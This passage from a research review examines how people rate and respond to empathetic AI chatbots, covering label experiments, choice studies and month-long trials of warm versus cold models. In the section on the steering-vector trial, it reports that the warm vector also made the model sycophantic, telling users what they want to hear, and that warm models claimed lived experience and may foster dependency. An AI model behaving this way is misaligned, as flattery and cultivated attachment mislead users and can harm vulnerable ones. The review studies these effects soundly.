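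Festor and colleagues present their work as challenging the idea that people rate sympathy lower when they think it comes from AI. Their first experiment is a weak challenge, because 31 per cent of participants could not correctly recall who they had been told wrote the advice. The researchers excluded those participants, but the others may not have paid much attention to the label either. The label's effect on the perceived quality of the advice had a p-value of 0.038, which most researchers would have counted as significant, but the study used a stricter threshold (p < 0.01). In the second experiment, which repeated the label on every page with a picture of a person or a robot, advice labelled as human scored 0.26 standard deviations higher for quality.

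### Choosing a human and rating the machine higher

Outside the laboratory, people usually know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and they can decide not to. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) therefore let participants choose between human and AI replies. In the first study, participants imagined a series of painful events, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. For each event, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source. They then rated how empathetic the reply was and how comforted, cared for and validated it made them feel.

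The next two studies used a similar procedure. In the fourth, participants wrote about six situations from their own lives and chose a source for the reply to each. About eight hours later, they began to receive replies to up to two of the situations, written for them by ChatGPT or by another online participant.

| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices for a human | Advantage of AI replies on a seven-point scale |
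|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Undergraduates | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
| 2 | 196 | Undergraduates | 57.8% | 0.84 (feeling heard) |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and other highly rated writers | 62.1% | 0.21 (feeling heard) |
| 4 | 148 | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 (feeling heard) |

Wenger and colleagues call this pattern the "AI empathy choice paradox", but it is less puzzling than the name implies. People chose before reading the reply, and they might want a human to know about their trouble even if that person expresses sympathy clumsily. The preference was also mild, with people choosing a human 58 per cent of the time.

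The figures in the last column depend on which writers the AI was compared with. Its advantage was about four times larger over undergraduates than over the selected writers in the third study. All of these writers were strangers to the reader, and Wenger and colleagues did not test how AI compares with a friend.

Another limitation is that people rated only replies from the source they had picked. Someone may pick AI for a particular problem because they expect a machine to handle it well. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found, according to its full title, that AI's support was better only when people had chosen it, although it shifted their preferences even when they had not. If that holds generally, the ratings Wenger and colleagues collected overstate how much an agent's sympathy would help someone who wanted to talk to a person.

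### Two explanations for the discount

One explanation is that people value sympathy partly for the effort behind it. A friend who listens to a long story gives up time and emotional energy, which shows that the friend cares. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes this view and points out that a chatbot gives up neither. On this account, people will still value a chatbot's sympathy less if its wording improves, because the chatbot still makes no sacrifice.

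The other explanation is that people rate AI messages lower because they expect little from AI. If so, this effect should shrink as they get used to good replies from machines. Cheryl Wakslak, one of the researchers behind the Bing Chat experiment, has said that the effects of the AI label may change, according to Labroots (2024).

If people value the effort and care behind a message, an AI label should lower ratings most for messages that claim to share a feeling or to care, and less for messages that only show understanding. Rubin and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised emotional sharing and care. In Zhao's replication, the label significantly lowered ratings for sharing and caring but not for understanding (p = 0.078). In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people also gave human-labelled replies lower ratings if they suspected that the writer had used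 AI, perhaps because the help suggested less effort. Zhao did not find a significant effect of that kind, but had far fewer participants.

By comparison, telling people that AI wrote a joke makes little difference to how funny they find it. If people simply expected AI to be bad with words, they should find its jokes less funny too. But a joke can be funny even if it took no effort to write.

Findings on medical advice fit the theory of low expectations better. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, the "AI" label lowered ratings of the advice's reliability by 0.28 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as it lowered ratings of empathy. The effort that caring takes can't explain the lower reliability ratings, because a medical fact is no less reliable when it is easy to produce. Advice attributed to a human working with AI was rated no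 better than advice attributed to AI alone.

The results on effort don't fully support either side. Wenger and colleagues found in all four of their studies that people thought more effort had gone into the AI replies, by 0.2 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Participants may have answered as though the machine were a person, or inferred effort from how detailed the reply was. But effort seemed to matter more in human replies. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.00 extra point of perceived empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. The cost theory would predict this difference, but people gave both ratings at the same time, so those who liked a reply may have rated it higher on everything.

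There is little sign so far that the discount is fading. The effect Zhao found in 2025 was at least as large as the original, though Zhao's participants were also older, with a median age of 46.5 compared with an average of 28.4 in the original study. Cameron says in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that people who use AI more often were no more willing to choose its empathy. But Rao and colleagues cite evidence that people enjoy AI's jokes more with repeated exposure. For messages of sympathy, effort and care seem to explain the discount better, with a more general distrust of AI adding to it. These studies did not follow the same people as they gained experience, which would be needed to test whether the discount fades.

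### When users would rather not be judged

Labelling a reply as AI can also improve people's mood. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late for a bookshop job because of a traffic jam. Participants heard a recording of their supervisor being rude about it, wrote a message about what had happened and then heard a supportive reply. The reply was the same for everyone, but half thought it came from a coworker and half from an AI system.

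The AI group reported less negative affect (by 0.28 standard deviations), less stress (0.37) and less anxiety (0.57). In a second experiment with 1,099 people, the reduction in negative affect was 0.23, and whether the human was a coworker or a stranger on a support hotline made no significant difference.

Raveendhran and Foulk argue that people relax with a machine because they don't expect it to judge them. In both experiments, the AI group worried less about what the support giver thought of them. The argument is plausible, but the researchers measured this worry at about the same time as mood, using similar questions. People who felt calmer for some other reason would probably have reported less worry and less negative mood. Both experiments also took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, when many participants would have had only a vague idea of what an "AI system" could say to them.

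The benefit to mood did not appear in a live conversation. In the third study, 448 people described a bad encounter of their own and got one message back, from either GPT-3.5 or another participant. Those who wrote to GPT-3.5 again worried less about being judged (0.43), but their negative affect, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly from the other group's. Raveendhran and Foulk had expected this, because real replies vary in quality and that variation can hide a small effect. Another possible explanation is that people who wrote to GPT-3.5 worried less about being judged but also missed the feeling that someone cared.

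That may reconcile these experiments with Rubin and colleagues' finding that a human label made people feel better. Someone whose boss has just humiliated them may mainly want to avoid further judgement, while someone whose relative has died may want another person to know about it. No experiment described here has tested this by giving the same labelled message to people with different needs.

Low expectations of AI can also lead people to judge a chatbot's empathy more favorably. In the fourth study, 499 people rated humans' capacity for empathy at 6.2 out of 7 and AI's at 2.8. All of them then talked to the same GPT-4o chatbot, but half believed it was a trained hotline worker. On a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected", the chatbot scored 71.9 among people who knew it was AI and 65.5 among those who thought it was human.

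This is consistent with the label studies, since a reply can exceed a low expectation and still seem less empathetic than one from a person. But it makes it harder to predict how reactions will change as people get used to AI. If they start to expect more of it, they may discount its sympathy less, but they will also be less pleasantly surprised.

It does not always matter whether users think they are talking to a machine or a person. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people disclosed their feelings over a 25-minute conversation and benefited emotionally whichever they believed. The chance to talk may have mattered more than who they thought was listening.

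### The user's mood and purpose

Heffner and colleagues found that a chatbot helped most when people were discussing painful topics, but their design could not show whether sad users benefit more from empathetic *wording*. Testing that requires varying both the user's mood and the agent's language.

Liao and Yan (2022), in *Are You Feeling Happy?*, studied students at an American university. Each student wrote about the best thing that had happened to them in the past week, the worst thing, or their last chore. They then discussed their studies with what they thought was a chatbot, though one of the researchers was typing its replies. One version used phrases like "I am sorry to hear that", and the other used "Got it".

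Students rated their satisfaction with the empathetic version about one point higher on a five-point scale. The chatbot's empathy seemed to matter most to those who had recalled something good. Liao and Yan conclude that designers should pay more attention to acknowledging happy users' feelings. The idea is appealing because most work on empathetic agents assumes an unhappy user, but only 26 students supplied usable data. Splitting them by mood and chatbot left three to six in each group, so one unusually enthusiastic student could have produced the pattern.

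Students first wrote a few sentences about their worst memory, a chore or their best memory. Each step from worst memory to chore to best memory raised mood before the chat by 1.29 points on a nine-point scale, then lowered it by 1.21 points between the start and end of the chat. The mood created by the writing probably wore off within minutes, as it would have done without a chatbot. Other researchers could mistake this for the chatbot cheering up sad students and lowering the mood of happy ones.

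A friendly manner may be most likely to backfire when the user is angry. In 2022, Crolic and colleagues reported that customers who arrived angry reacted worse to a more humanlike chatbot than to a less humanlike one, an effect not seen in customers who weren't angry. The researchers argued that a humanlike agent raises hopes of a competent solution, and that angry people punish it more harshly when it falls short. Similarly, the University of South Florida later reported that mirroring customers' frustration did harm.

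In the customer research, people were angry with the company the chatbot represented. In Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments, a supervisor or another third party had provoked the participants, and the agent was on their side. An apology that sounds kind from a bystander can sound like stalling from the business that lost the customer's parcel. The target of a user's anger may therefore matter as much as its strength, though these studies did not compare the two situations directly. The customer research also measured reactions to the service, not changes in the customers' mood.

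Users who only want to get something done may not want much sympathy or humour. Hernandez, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Affective Conversational Agents*, asked 745 employees of a large American technology company for which uses they would like an agent to recognise emotions, respond to them or simulate its own. While 84 per cent wanted at least one of these abilities for writing personal emails, only about half did for help with writing code more quickly and accurately. An average of 62 per cent across 32 uses wanted an agent to respond to their emotions, and 35 per cent wanted it to simulate feelings.

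Respondents to the same survey disagreed about using emotionally skilled agents for emotional support. When Hernandez and colleagues asked for the best place for such an agent, the most common answer was mental health and emotional support (28 per cent). When they asked for the worst place, 19 per cent named emotional support and healthcare. A designer who followed the most common answer would give a sizeable minority what they least wanted. Most respondents had less than six months' experience with such agents, and what people ask for may differ from what improves their mood.

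### Lasting differences between people

Researchers call a characteristic a moderator if it changes the size or direction of an effect. Moderators are easy to confuse with characteristics that only predict higher or lower scores. Suppose cheerful people give every chatbot higher ratings, empathetic or not. Cheerfulness then predicts ratings but doesn't moderate the effect of empathy. To show moderation, a researcher has to find that the difference in ratings between an empathetic and a non-empathetic chatbot is larger for cheerful people than for others.

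Most of the evidence on lasting differences falls short of that standard.

| Characteristic | What researchers found | Does it show moderation? |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to AI | People with more positive attitudes gave all the advice higher ratings in both of Festor and colleagues' experiments | No, correlation only |
| Frequency of AI use | Frequent users were no more likely to choose AI empathy, according to Penn State | No sign of it |
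| Age | No relationship with ratings in either of Festor and colleagues' experiments | Not tested |
| Personality and emotional habits | Some traits went with wanting emotionally skilled agents in Hernandez and colleagues' survey | No, correlation only |
| Depression | Heffner and colleagues adjusted for symptoms when comparing chatting with journaling | No, adjustment only |
| Loneliness | Wenger and colleagues name it as a question for future research | Not tested |
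| Attachment style | None of the experiments described here measured it | Not tested |
| Culture | Raveendhran and Foulk studied only employed Americans and warn that norms about judgement differ elsewhere | Not tested |

The evidence is strongest for prior beliefs about AI. Festor and colleagues twice found a link between people's attitudes to AI and their ratings of advice, and in Rao and colleagues' experiment, people who considered AI more trustworthy showed a stronger late brain response to its jokes. But Festor and colleagues report that enthusiasts rated the advice more highly overall, which could mean either that they don't mind an AI label or simply that they are generous raters. To support the first explanation, the researchers would need to show that the label made less difference to enthusiasts than to sceptics.

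Participants' own capacity for empathy was not related to their ratings in either experiment. Men rated the advice lower in quality in the first experiment but not in the second, which is a good reason to be wary of group differences that have appeared only once.

The gap in the evidence on loneliness and depression is more serious, because lonely and depressed people are an obvious audience for companion apps. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* notes that people who turn to AI for support often have no human support. For them, the choice between a human and a machine in Wenger and colleagues' experiments is unrealistic, and the relevant comparison is between the machine and nobody. They might gain more than the average participant because their need is greater, or less because a machine's sympathy reminds them of what they lack. The studies described so far are consistent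 with either outcome.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Empathetic language can affect individual users even when its average effect is near zero. Suppose an invented trial measures changes in mood on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the users want to talk about their day, and half want help with a form. An empathetic agent pleases the first group and annoys the second, so the changes in mood could cancel out in the average.

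| Users | Neutral agent | Empathetic agent | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to talk | +9 | +17 | +8 |
| Want help with a form | +9 | +3 | −6 |
| Everyone | +9 | +10 | +1 |

Empathetic wording helps half the users and harms the other half, but a researcher who reported only the average in the bottom row would conclude that it makes almost no difference. The developer should use it only with people who want to talk. Averages can also hide rarer problems, such as signs of dependency in a minority of long-term users.

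To detect the split, the researcher has to compare the two effects. The gap between them is 8 − (−6) = 14 points. If individual changes in mood have a standard deviation of 20 points and each of the four groups has *n* people, the standard error of that gap is

20 × √(4 ÷ *n*).

A trial of 60 people has 15 in each group and a standard error of 10.3 points. The true gap is only 1.4 times that, so it would have about a 27 per cent chance of being statistically significant in the trial. With 20 people in total, the chance falls to about 11 per cent. An 80 per cent chance would take 64 people in each group, or 256 in total.

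A 14-point gap is also an optimistic assumption. If empathetic wording raised mood by 4 points in one group and lowered it by 2 in the other, the researcher would need about 1,400 people to detect the 6-point gap. The studies by Dragut, Brun, Darwesh and their colleagues, like Liao and Yan's, each had 60 participants or fewer, too few to show reliably whether the agent helped some users and harmed others.

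The researcher couldn't spot the problem from the spread of the results, either. Mixing the two kinds of user in the invented trial would raise the empathetic group's standard deviation only from 20 to 21.2 points, much too small a change to notice with 30 people.

Chance can also make users with the same preference look like different types. In Wenger and colleagues' first study, 25 per cent of participants chose AI in most of the 20 rounds, which could suggest that a sizeable group prefers a machine's sympathy. But if every participant had the same preference and picked a human with a probability of 57.1 per cent in each round, about 19 per cent would still choose AI in most rounds. For the second study, the same calculation predicts about 18 per cent, and the actual figure was 16 per cent.

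The fourth study, which used people's real problems, gives slightly stronger evidence that such a group exists. In that study, 26 per cent of participants mostly chose AI, compared with about 20 per cent expected by chance. But six choices per person are too few to tell which participants belonged to the group.

Measuring the same person repeatedly would help with both problems. If each user had several conversations with an empathetic agent and several with a neutral one, in random order, a researcher could begin to tell a consistent personal reaction from a good or bad day. This would work only if the empathetic wording kept its effect from one conversation to the next.

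## What happens to the effect over weeks of use

The effect of a warm, joking manner on mood carries over from one conversation to the next, but it is small and seems to fade. The best evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports two randomised trials with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks. Those with a warm model enjoyed it less as the month went on, but became sadder about the conversations ending. Their emotional and social health ended up no better than that of people who talked to a cold model.

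### Setting a model's warmth by number

Kirk and colleagues varied relationship-seeking, their term for behaviour that invites a bond. A relationship-seeking model jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, reveals more about itself over time and shows interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding model is formal and impersonal.

Researchers usually change an agent's manner with written instructions, which give only rough control. Nobody knows whether "be very warm" produces twice the warmth of "be warm", and users can override both instructions by asking the agent to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead.

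A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction. A multiplier, λ (lambda), sets the strength of the push:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

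In an invented example with only three numbers per list, if the activations are (2, −1, 0.5), the vector is (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) and λ is 0.5, the steered activations are (2.2, −0.9, 0.2). If λ is zero, the model's behaviour is unchanged. A negative λ pushes the model towards coldness.

To find the right vector, the researchers had language models write thousands of conversations with two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. For each pair, the training procedure calculates

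(change in log-probability of the seeking reply) − (change in log-probability of the avoiding reply),

where each change is the difference that the vector makes. The procedure adjusts the vector so that adding it makes this quantity positive and subtracting it makes the quantity negative. The rest of the model stays the same. Kirk and colleagues applied the finished vector at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

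The vector gave finer control than instructions did. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, each unit of λ raised the model's score by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in written instructions raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.83 and GPT-4o's by 0.78. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through, such as "act more like a tool", the steered model's score changed by less than a quarter of a point, compared with about four points for models that relied on instructions.

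In a calibration study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, but not noticeably less coherent. The researchers could therefore plot people's reactions against the strength of the behaviour as a dose-response curve. Such a curve can show that a moderate amount works better than a large one, which a comparison between "warm" and "cold" would miss.

### A month of conversations

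Each participant in the four-week trial was randomly assigned one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a topic (their own wellbeing or British policy), and a model that either did or did not remember previous conversations. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes. About 400 people used each strength. Of those who began the conversations, 91 per cent stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ between the versions.

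The main comparison is between the two positive strengths, combined, and the two negative ones. All measures below run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average advantage of relationship-seeking models | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness of mood after a conversation | 2.53 | Fell by 0.12 a session with seeking models and 0.04 with avoiding ones |
| How engaging the model was | 7.40 | Advantage shrank from 11 to 4 |
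| How helpful the model was | 0.22 (not significant) | Advantage did not change significantly |
| Feeling understood by the model | 10.34 | Fell with all models, faster with seeking ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.04 | Rose with all models, faster with seeking ones |

Only the roughly 1,000 people who discussed their wellbeing rated their mood, using a valence-arousal grid before and after each conversation. The analysis adjusts for their mood beforehand. The advantage of 2.53 points (95 per cent interval 1.37 to 3.69) is real but small. Rose, the chatbot that consoled people after a social rejection, outperformed an online form by the equivalent of about 5 points on this scale.

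The decline of 0.12 points a session adds up to 2.3 points between the first session and the twentieth. Mood after conversations with the cold models also fell, by 0.04 points a session, so only about 0.08 points of the decline per session can be due to warmth wearing off. If both trends were straight lines, the warm models' advantage would have shrunk from about 3.3 points to about 1.8 over the twenty sessions. This estimate is rough because the decline with the cold models was not statistically significant and the true difference between the two trends could be larger or smaller.

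Ratings of how engaging the models were changed more clearly. The advantage of relationship-seeking models shrank by 62 per cent over 20 sessions. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, while those of relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. Habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, therefore explains only part of the change. Slightly more than half of the narrowing happened because people came to find the relationship-avoiding models more engaging.

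People liked moderate warmth best. Engagement peaked at a strength of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. The explanation may be more ordinary, since people also tend to back away from human strangers who are too friendly too soon. Many commercial models may already be near the most appealing strength. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that scores rose each year, with a 2025 median equivalent to λ = 0.28.

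People who discussed their feelings with the model initially found it more likeable and engaging than people who discussed policy, but this advantage also faded. Over the whole month, they rated it 4.3 points less helpful than the policy group did. People noticed the model's memory, but it made little difference to how much they liked the model.

### No gain in health

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and contact with other people before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into scores for emotional health and social health. Relationship-seeking models had an effect of 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals exclude even a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

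It is harder to tell whether a month of conversations with any of the models helped. The second trial partly answers this, because its 1,506 participants talked to a model once and returned about a month later. Compared with them, people who discussed policy every weekday had emotional health 0.09 standard deviations better, while those who discussed their feelings did not differ. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations might have gained more by talking about something else.

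That suggestion is tentative because participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials, so the groups may have differed from the start. The published interval for the policy group, 0.08 to 0.25, is also lopsided around its estimate of 0.09, which suggests a misprint. The comparison within the larger trial is more reliable because topics were assigned at random. In that trial, people who discussed their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed policy, a difference too small for most of them to notice.

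### Enjoying it less and missing it more

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which means getting pleasure from it, and wanting it, which means being motivated to seek it out. The two usually go together, but someone can keep checking a social media feed long after it stops being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same gap between liking and wanting in people's feelings about the models.

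Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were finished for the week. Agreement was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and it rose faster with more relationship-seeking models. Over the same period, participants felt less and less understood by the models.

The rise in sadness is less convincing than the difference between the models. The rise came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose access for good. In earlier weeks, the question had been about a break until Monday. People may therefore have reported more sadness on the last Friday even if their attachment had not been growing.

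To avoid relying only on questionnaires, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers would be shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the model and leaving immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, yet 44 per cent did it. After a single conversation, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which works out at roughly 28 per cent. Some of these goodbyes were probably just good manners, but those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness, averaging 65.6 compared with 35.9 for those who left.

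The goodbyes are not clear evidence that warmth was responsible. They were most common with moderately relationship-seeking models but also fairly common with the coldest one, and the overall difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was not significant. Participants' intentions are clearer evidence. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, participants rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to look for AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

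Talking to relationship-seeking models also led participants to place their model 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, although the average participant still considered it more of a tool. It made participants 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious.

### One additional case for every 23 people

Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking for the model rose or fell during the month, and whether their sadness at the end of each week rose or fell.

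| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Among users of relationship-seeking models, 23 per cent liked the model less but missed it more, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of developing dependency. Many users of the cold models had the same profile, so the 23 per cent figure does not measure how many people became dependent because their model was relationship-seeking.

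The number needed to harm measures the difference. Epidemiologists use it to express how many people have to be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

For relationship-seeking models compared with avoiding ones, the result was 23. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, that implies risks of about 24.8 and 20.5 per cent:

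1 ÷ (0.248 − 0.205) = 1 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 23.

If 23 people used a warm model, five or six would have the profile, and four or five would have had it with a cold model too.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and would be 0.05 in the usual two-sided test. The 95 per cent interval runs from about one additional case in 12 people to practically none. The evidence is stronger for people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional conversations, the combination most like a companion app. Compared with people who discussed policy with a cold model, they had one additional case for every 11 people, with a range of roughly one in 7 to one in 35.

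What counts as a case is debatable. The classification depends on the direction of each trend, so it treats a one-point drop in liking the same as a collapse, though Kirk and colleagues checked the size of the changes separately. The last-week jump in sadness would also have moved people into the left-hand column. Although the measure has "harm" in its name, people could be placed in the bottom-left corner without showing any loss of control or damage to their lives.

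### What the comparison leaves open

The trial measured the effects of a whole manner of speaking over a month, but not which part of it mattered, because humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and interest in the user all rose and fell together with λ. Users may have tired of the jokes but still liked the interest in them, or the claims of lived experience may have put people off at λ = 1. The vector also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model's scores on sycophancy tests rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5, slightly beyond the range used in the trial. Some of the improvement in mood may therefore have come from being agreed with.

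The main comparison also lacks a neutral control, so part of the gap may come from the cold models being unpleasant. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8 per cent felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for the other four. Kirk and colleagues included an unmodified model but made it secondary because users could talk it into a different style. If mood rose in a straight line with λ, it would have been only about 1.3 points higher with the warm models than with the unmodified one, half of the 2.53-point gap.

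Llama-3.1-70B was well behind the best models by the time of the trial in spring 2025. A more capable model might repeat itself less, which could keep users interested for longer or make them more attached. The participants were a cross-section of British adults, paid to take part. A third of them had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 per cent did so daily, so the averages are weak evidence about people who already depend on a companion app.

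### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A second four-week trial used a more natural range of agents but had less control over them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly gave each person a text version, a professional voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. They also assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

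Comparing the two voices comes closest to testing emotional language, although the expressive voice differed in tone as well as words. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the effect of the expressive voice on loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use among the preregistered questions. Neither paper's main outcomes include momentary mood.

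In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, at least if they did not use the agent much. But in the revised version of the paper, from October 2025, they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

Some of those effects may come from how the first analysis handled time. It compared people who spent the same amount of time with their chatbots, but the type of chatbot influenced how long people used it. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Someone who spent six minutes a day was therefore typical of the expressive-voice group but unusually keen for the text group. Matching people on time compares different kinds of user, which undoes some of the benefit of assigning them at random.

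Both versions found that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less and showed more signs of dependence. This result attracted a lot of attention, but how long people talked was not randomly assigned. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people who were already lonelier talked more. They could not adjust for events during the month. For example, someone who breaks up with a partner in the second week may become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more as a result.

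The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot helped, because everyone in it used one. Loneliness and socialising fell very slightly across all the groups, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The revised results agree with those of Kirk and colleagues, who found that warmth had no benefit for loneliness.

### Company from a stranger or a word game

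A team at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another first-year student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

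This study is a fairly demanding test of empathetic language. PsyPost reports that the researchers instructed the chatbot to listen actively, validate emotions and express care, and that students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with it, about as many as others exchanged with a human partner. The result probably doesn't conflict with Heffner and colleagues' finding that people rated their happiness higher immediately after using a chatbot than after writing in a journal, because that finding concerns how people feel at the end of a conversation rather than how lonely they are after two weeks.

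One of the researchers made the same distinction when she told 404 Media that people do feel less lonely or more connected right after talking to AI, but that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard." She compared it to eating candy. The comparison may be too harsh, since the chatbot did the students no measurable harm, but it fits the small and shrinking gains in mood that Kirk and colleagues recorded.

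Unlike a chatbot, the human partners were fellow first-year students at the same university who could become friends, or at least people to recognise in a lecture. The trial therefore does not show that the humans wrote more comforting messages, and other experiments suggest that their messages may well have been less comforting than the chatbot's.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over three weeks. Participants spent at least ten minutes on their assigned activity nearly every day. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, but its users reported a stronger desire to connect socially than the word-game players after one week and after two. The chatbot may have encouraged them to seek company, or it may have reminded them that they lacked it.

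With 183 participants, this trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the UBC comparison of a chatbot with a journal had similar limits, so neither rules out a modest benefit. They are more informative when read alongside Kirk and colleagues' much larger trial, although that trial compared different models with each other rather than with no chatbot use.

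### Why longer studies look worse

Studies of people who already use companion apps tend to find worse outcomes than the trials do. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people who relied on it had less contact with other people.

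Only 439 of the users, or 37 per cent, answered the second survey. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it cannot fully show what happened to the people who dropped out. With two surveys, it is also hard to tell what came first. A person whose friends move away has less human contact, may feel worse and may turn to a chatbot as a result.

Chatbot use and loneliness probably influence each other. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers by Dong and colleagues, which linked chatbot use to later loneliness and loneliness to later chatbot use. But the trials were unlikely to detect one of the main ways chatbots might do harm, which is by replacing time with other people. Five to ten minutes a day takes very little time away from friends, whereas someone who spends whole evenings with a companion chatbot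 may give up a good deal of human company. A trial that assigned people to that much use could detect the harm, but would be difficult to justify ethically.

### Systems built for treatment

General-purpose chatbots may also be less likely to provide lasting benefits than chatbots built for psychological treatment. In a 2025 randomised trial of one such treatment chatbot, Therabot, Heinz and colleagues found that people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more over four weeks than people on a waiting list. Kirk and colleagues cite the trial when they limit their conclusions to general-purpose AI that people use for emotional support.

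Both trials could be right, for several reasons. Therabot's users had symptoms to reduce, while a cross-section of the public has less room to improve. Therabot was also designed to apply methods from therapy, whereas Kirk and colleagues' model was designed only to be warmer or colder. Finally, Therabot was compared with a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are receiving nothing, which tends to make a treatment look better than it would if compared with another activity.

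The Therabot results can't be credited to empathetic wording, because the trial had no neutral control. But the null results on warm chatbots don't rule out that a conversational agent can improve mental health over a month.

### Whether the bond is attachment or addiction

Kirk and colleagues call sadness at the end of a week "separation distress" and regard it as a marker of attachment. In a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo questions whether the evidence supports such terms. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the team examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies show personally meaningful connections but do not show true attachment or a distinct addiction.

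In attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain bonds between people, an attachment figure serves four functions. The evidence Dolan describes does not include the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but the same standard can be applied to that trial's measures.

| Function of an attachment figure | Closest measure in the four-week trial |
|---|---|
| The person wants to stay close to it | Intention to seek AI companionship in future |
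| The person turns to it when distressed | Wish to discuss problems with the model between sessions |
| It gives the person the security to explore | None |
| Separation from it causes distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over |

These measures only partly match attachment. Wanting AI companionship in general differs from wanting to be near one particular model, and agreeing on a slider that it is sad to stop is much milder than feeling distress. The trial shows that a warm manner strengthens some of the feelings that make up attachment, but it doesn't establish whether many people became attached in the full sense.

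Dolan reports that the original records of the review's literature search did not survive, so Impram and colleagues had to recheck the included studies and do not present their 12 as a complete set. Another limitation is that the review is narrative, so it interprets studies without pooling their results. Its conclusion that the evidence falls short depends partly on having found every study, though its argument about definitions does not.

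Addiction requires still more. According to Dolan, use becomes problematic when people lose control of it, let it crowd out other priorities or continue despite real harm. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* similarly reserves the word "dependence" for impaired control or harm. By that standard, someone who chats with a companion every night but still sleeps, works and sees friends as before is not dependent, even if they are very fond of it.

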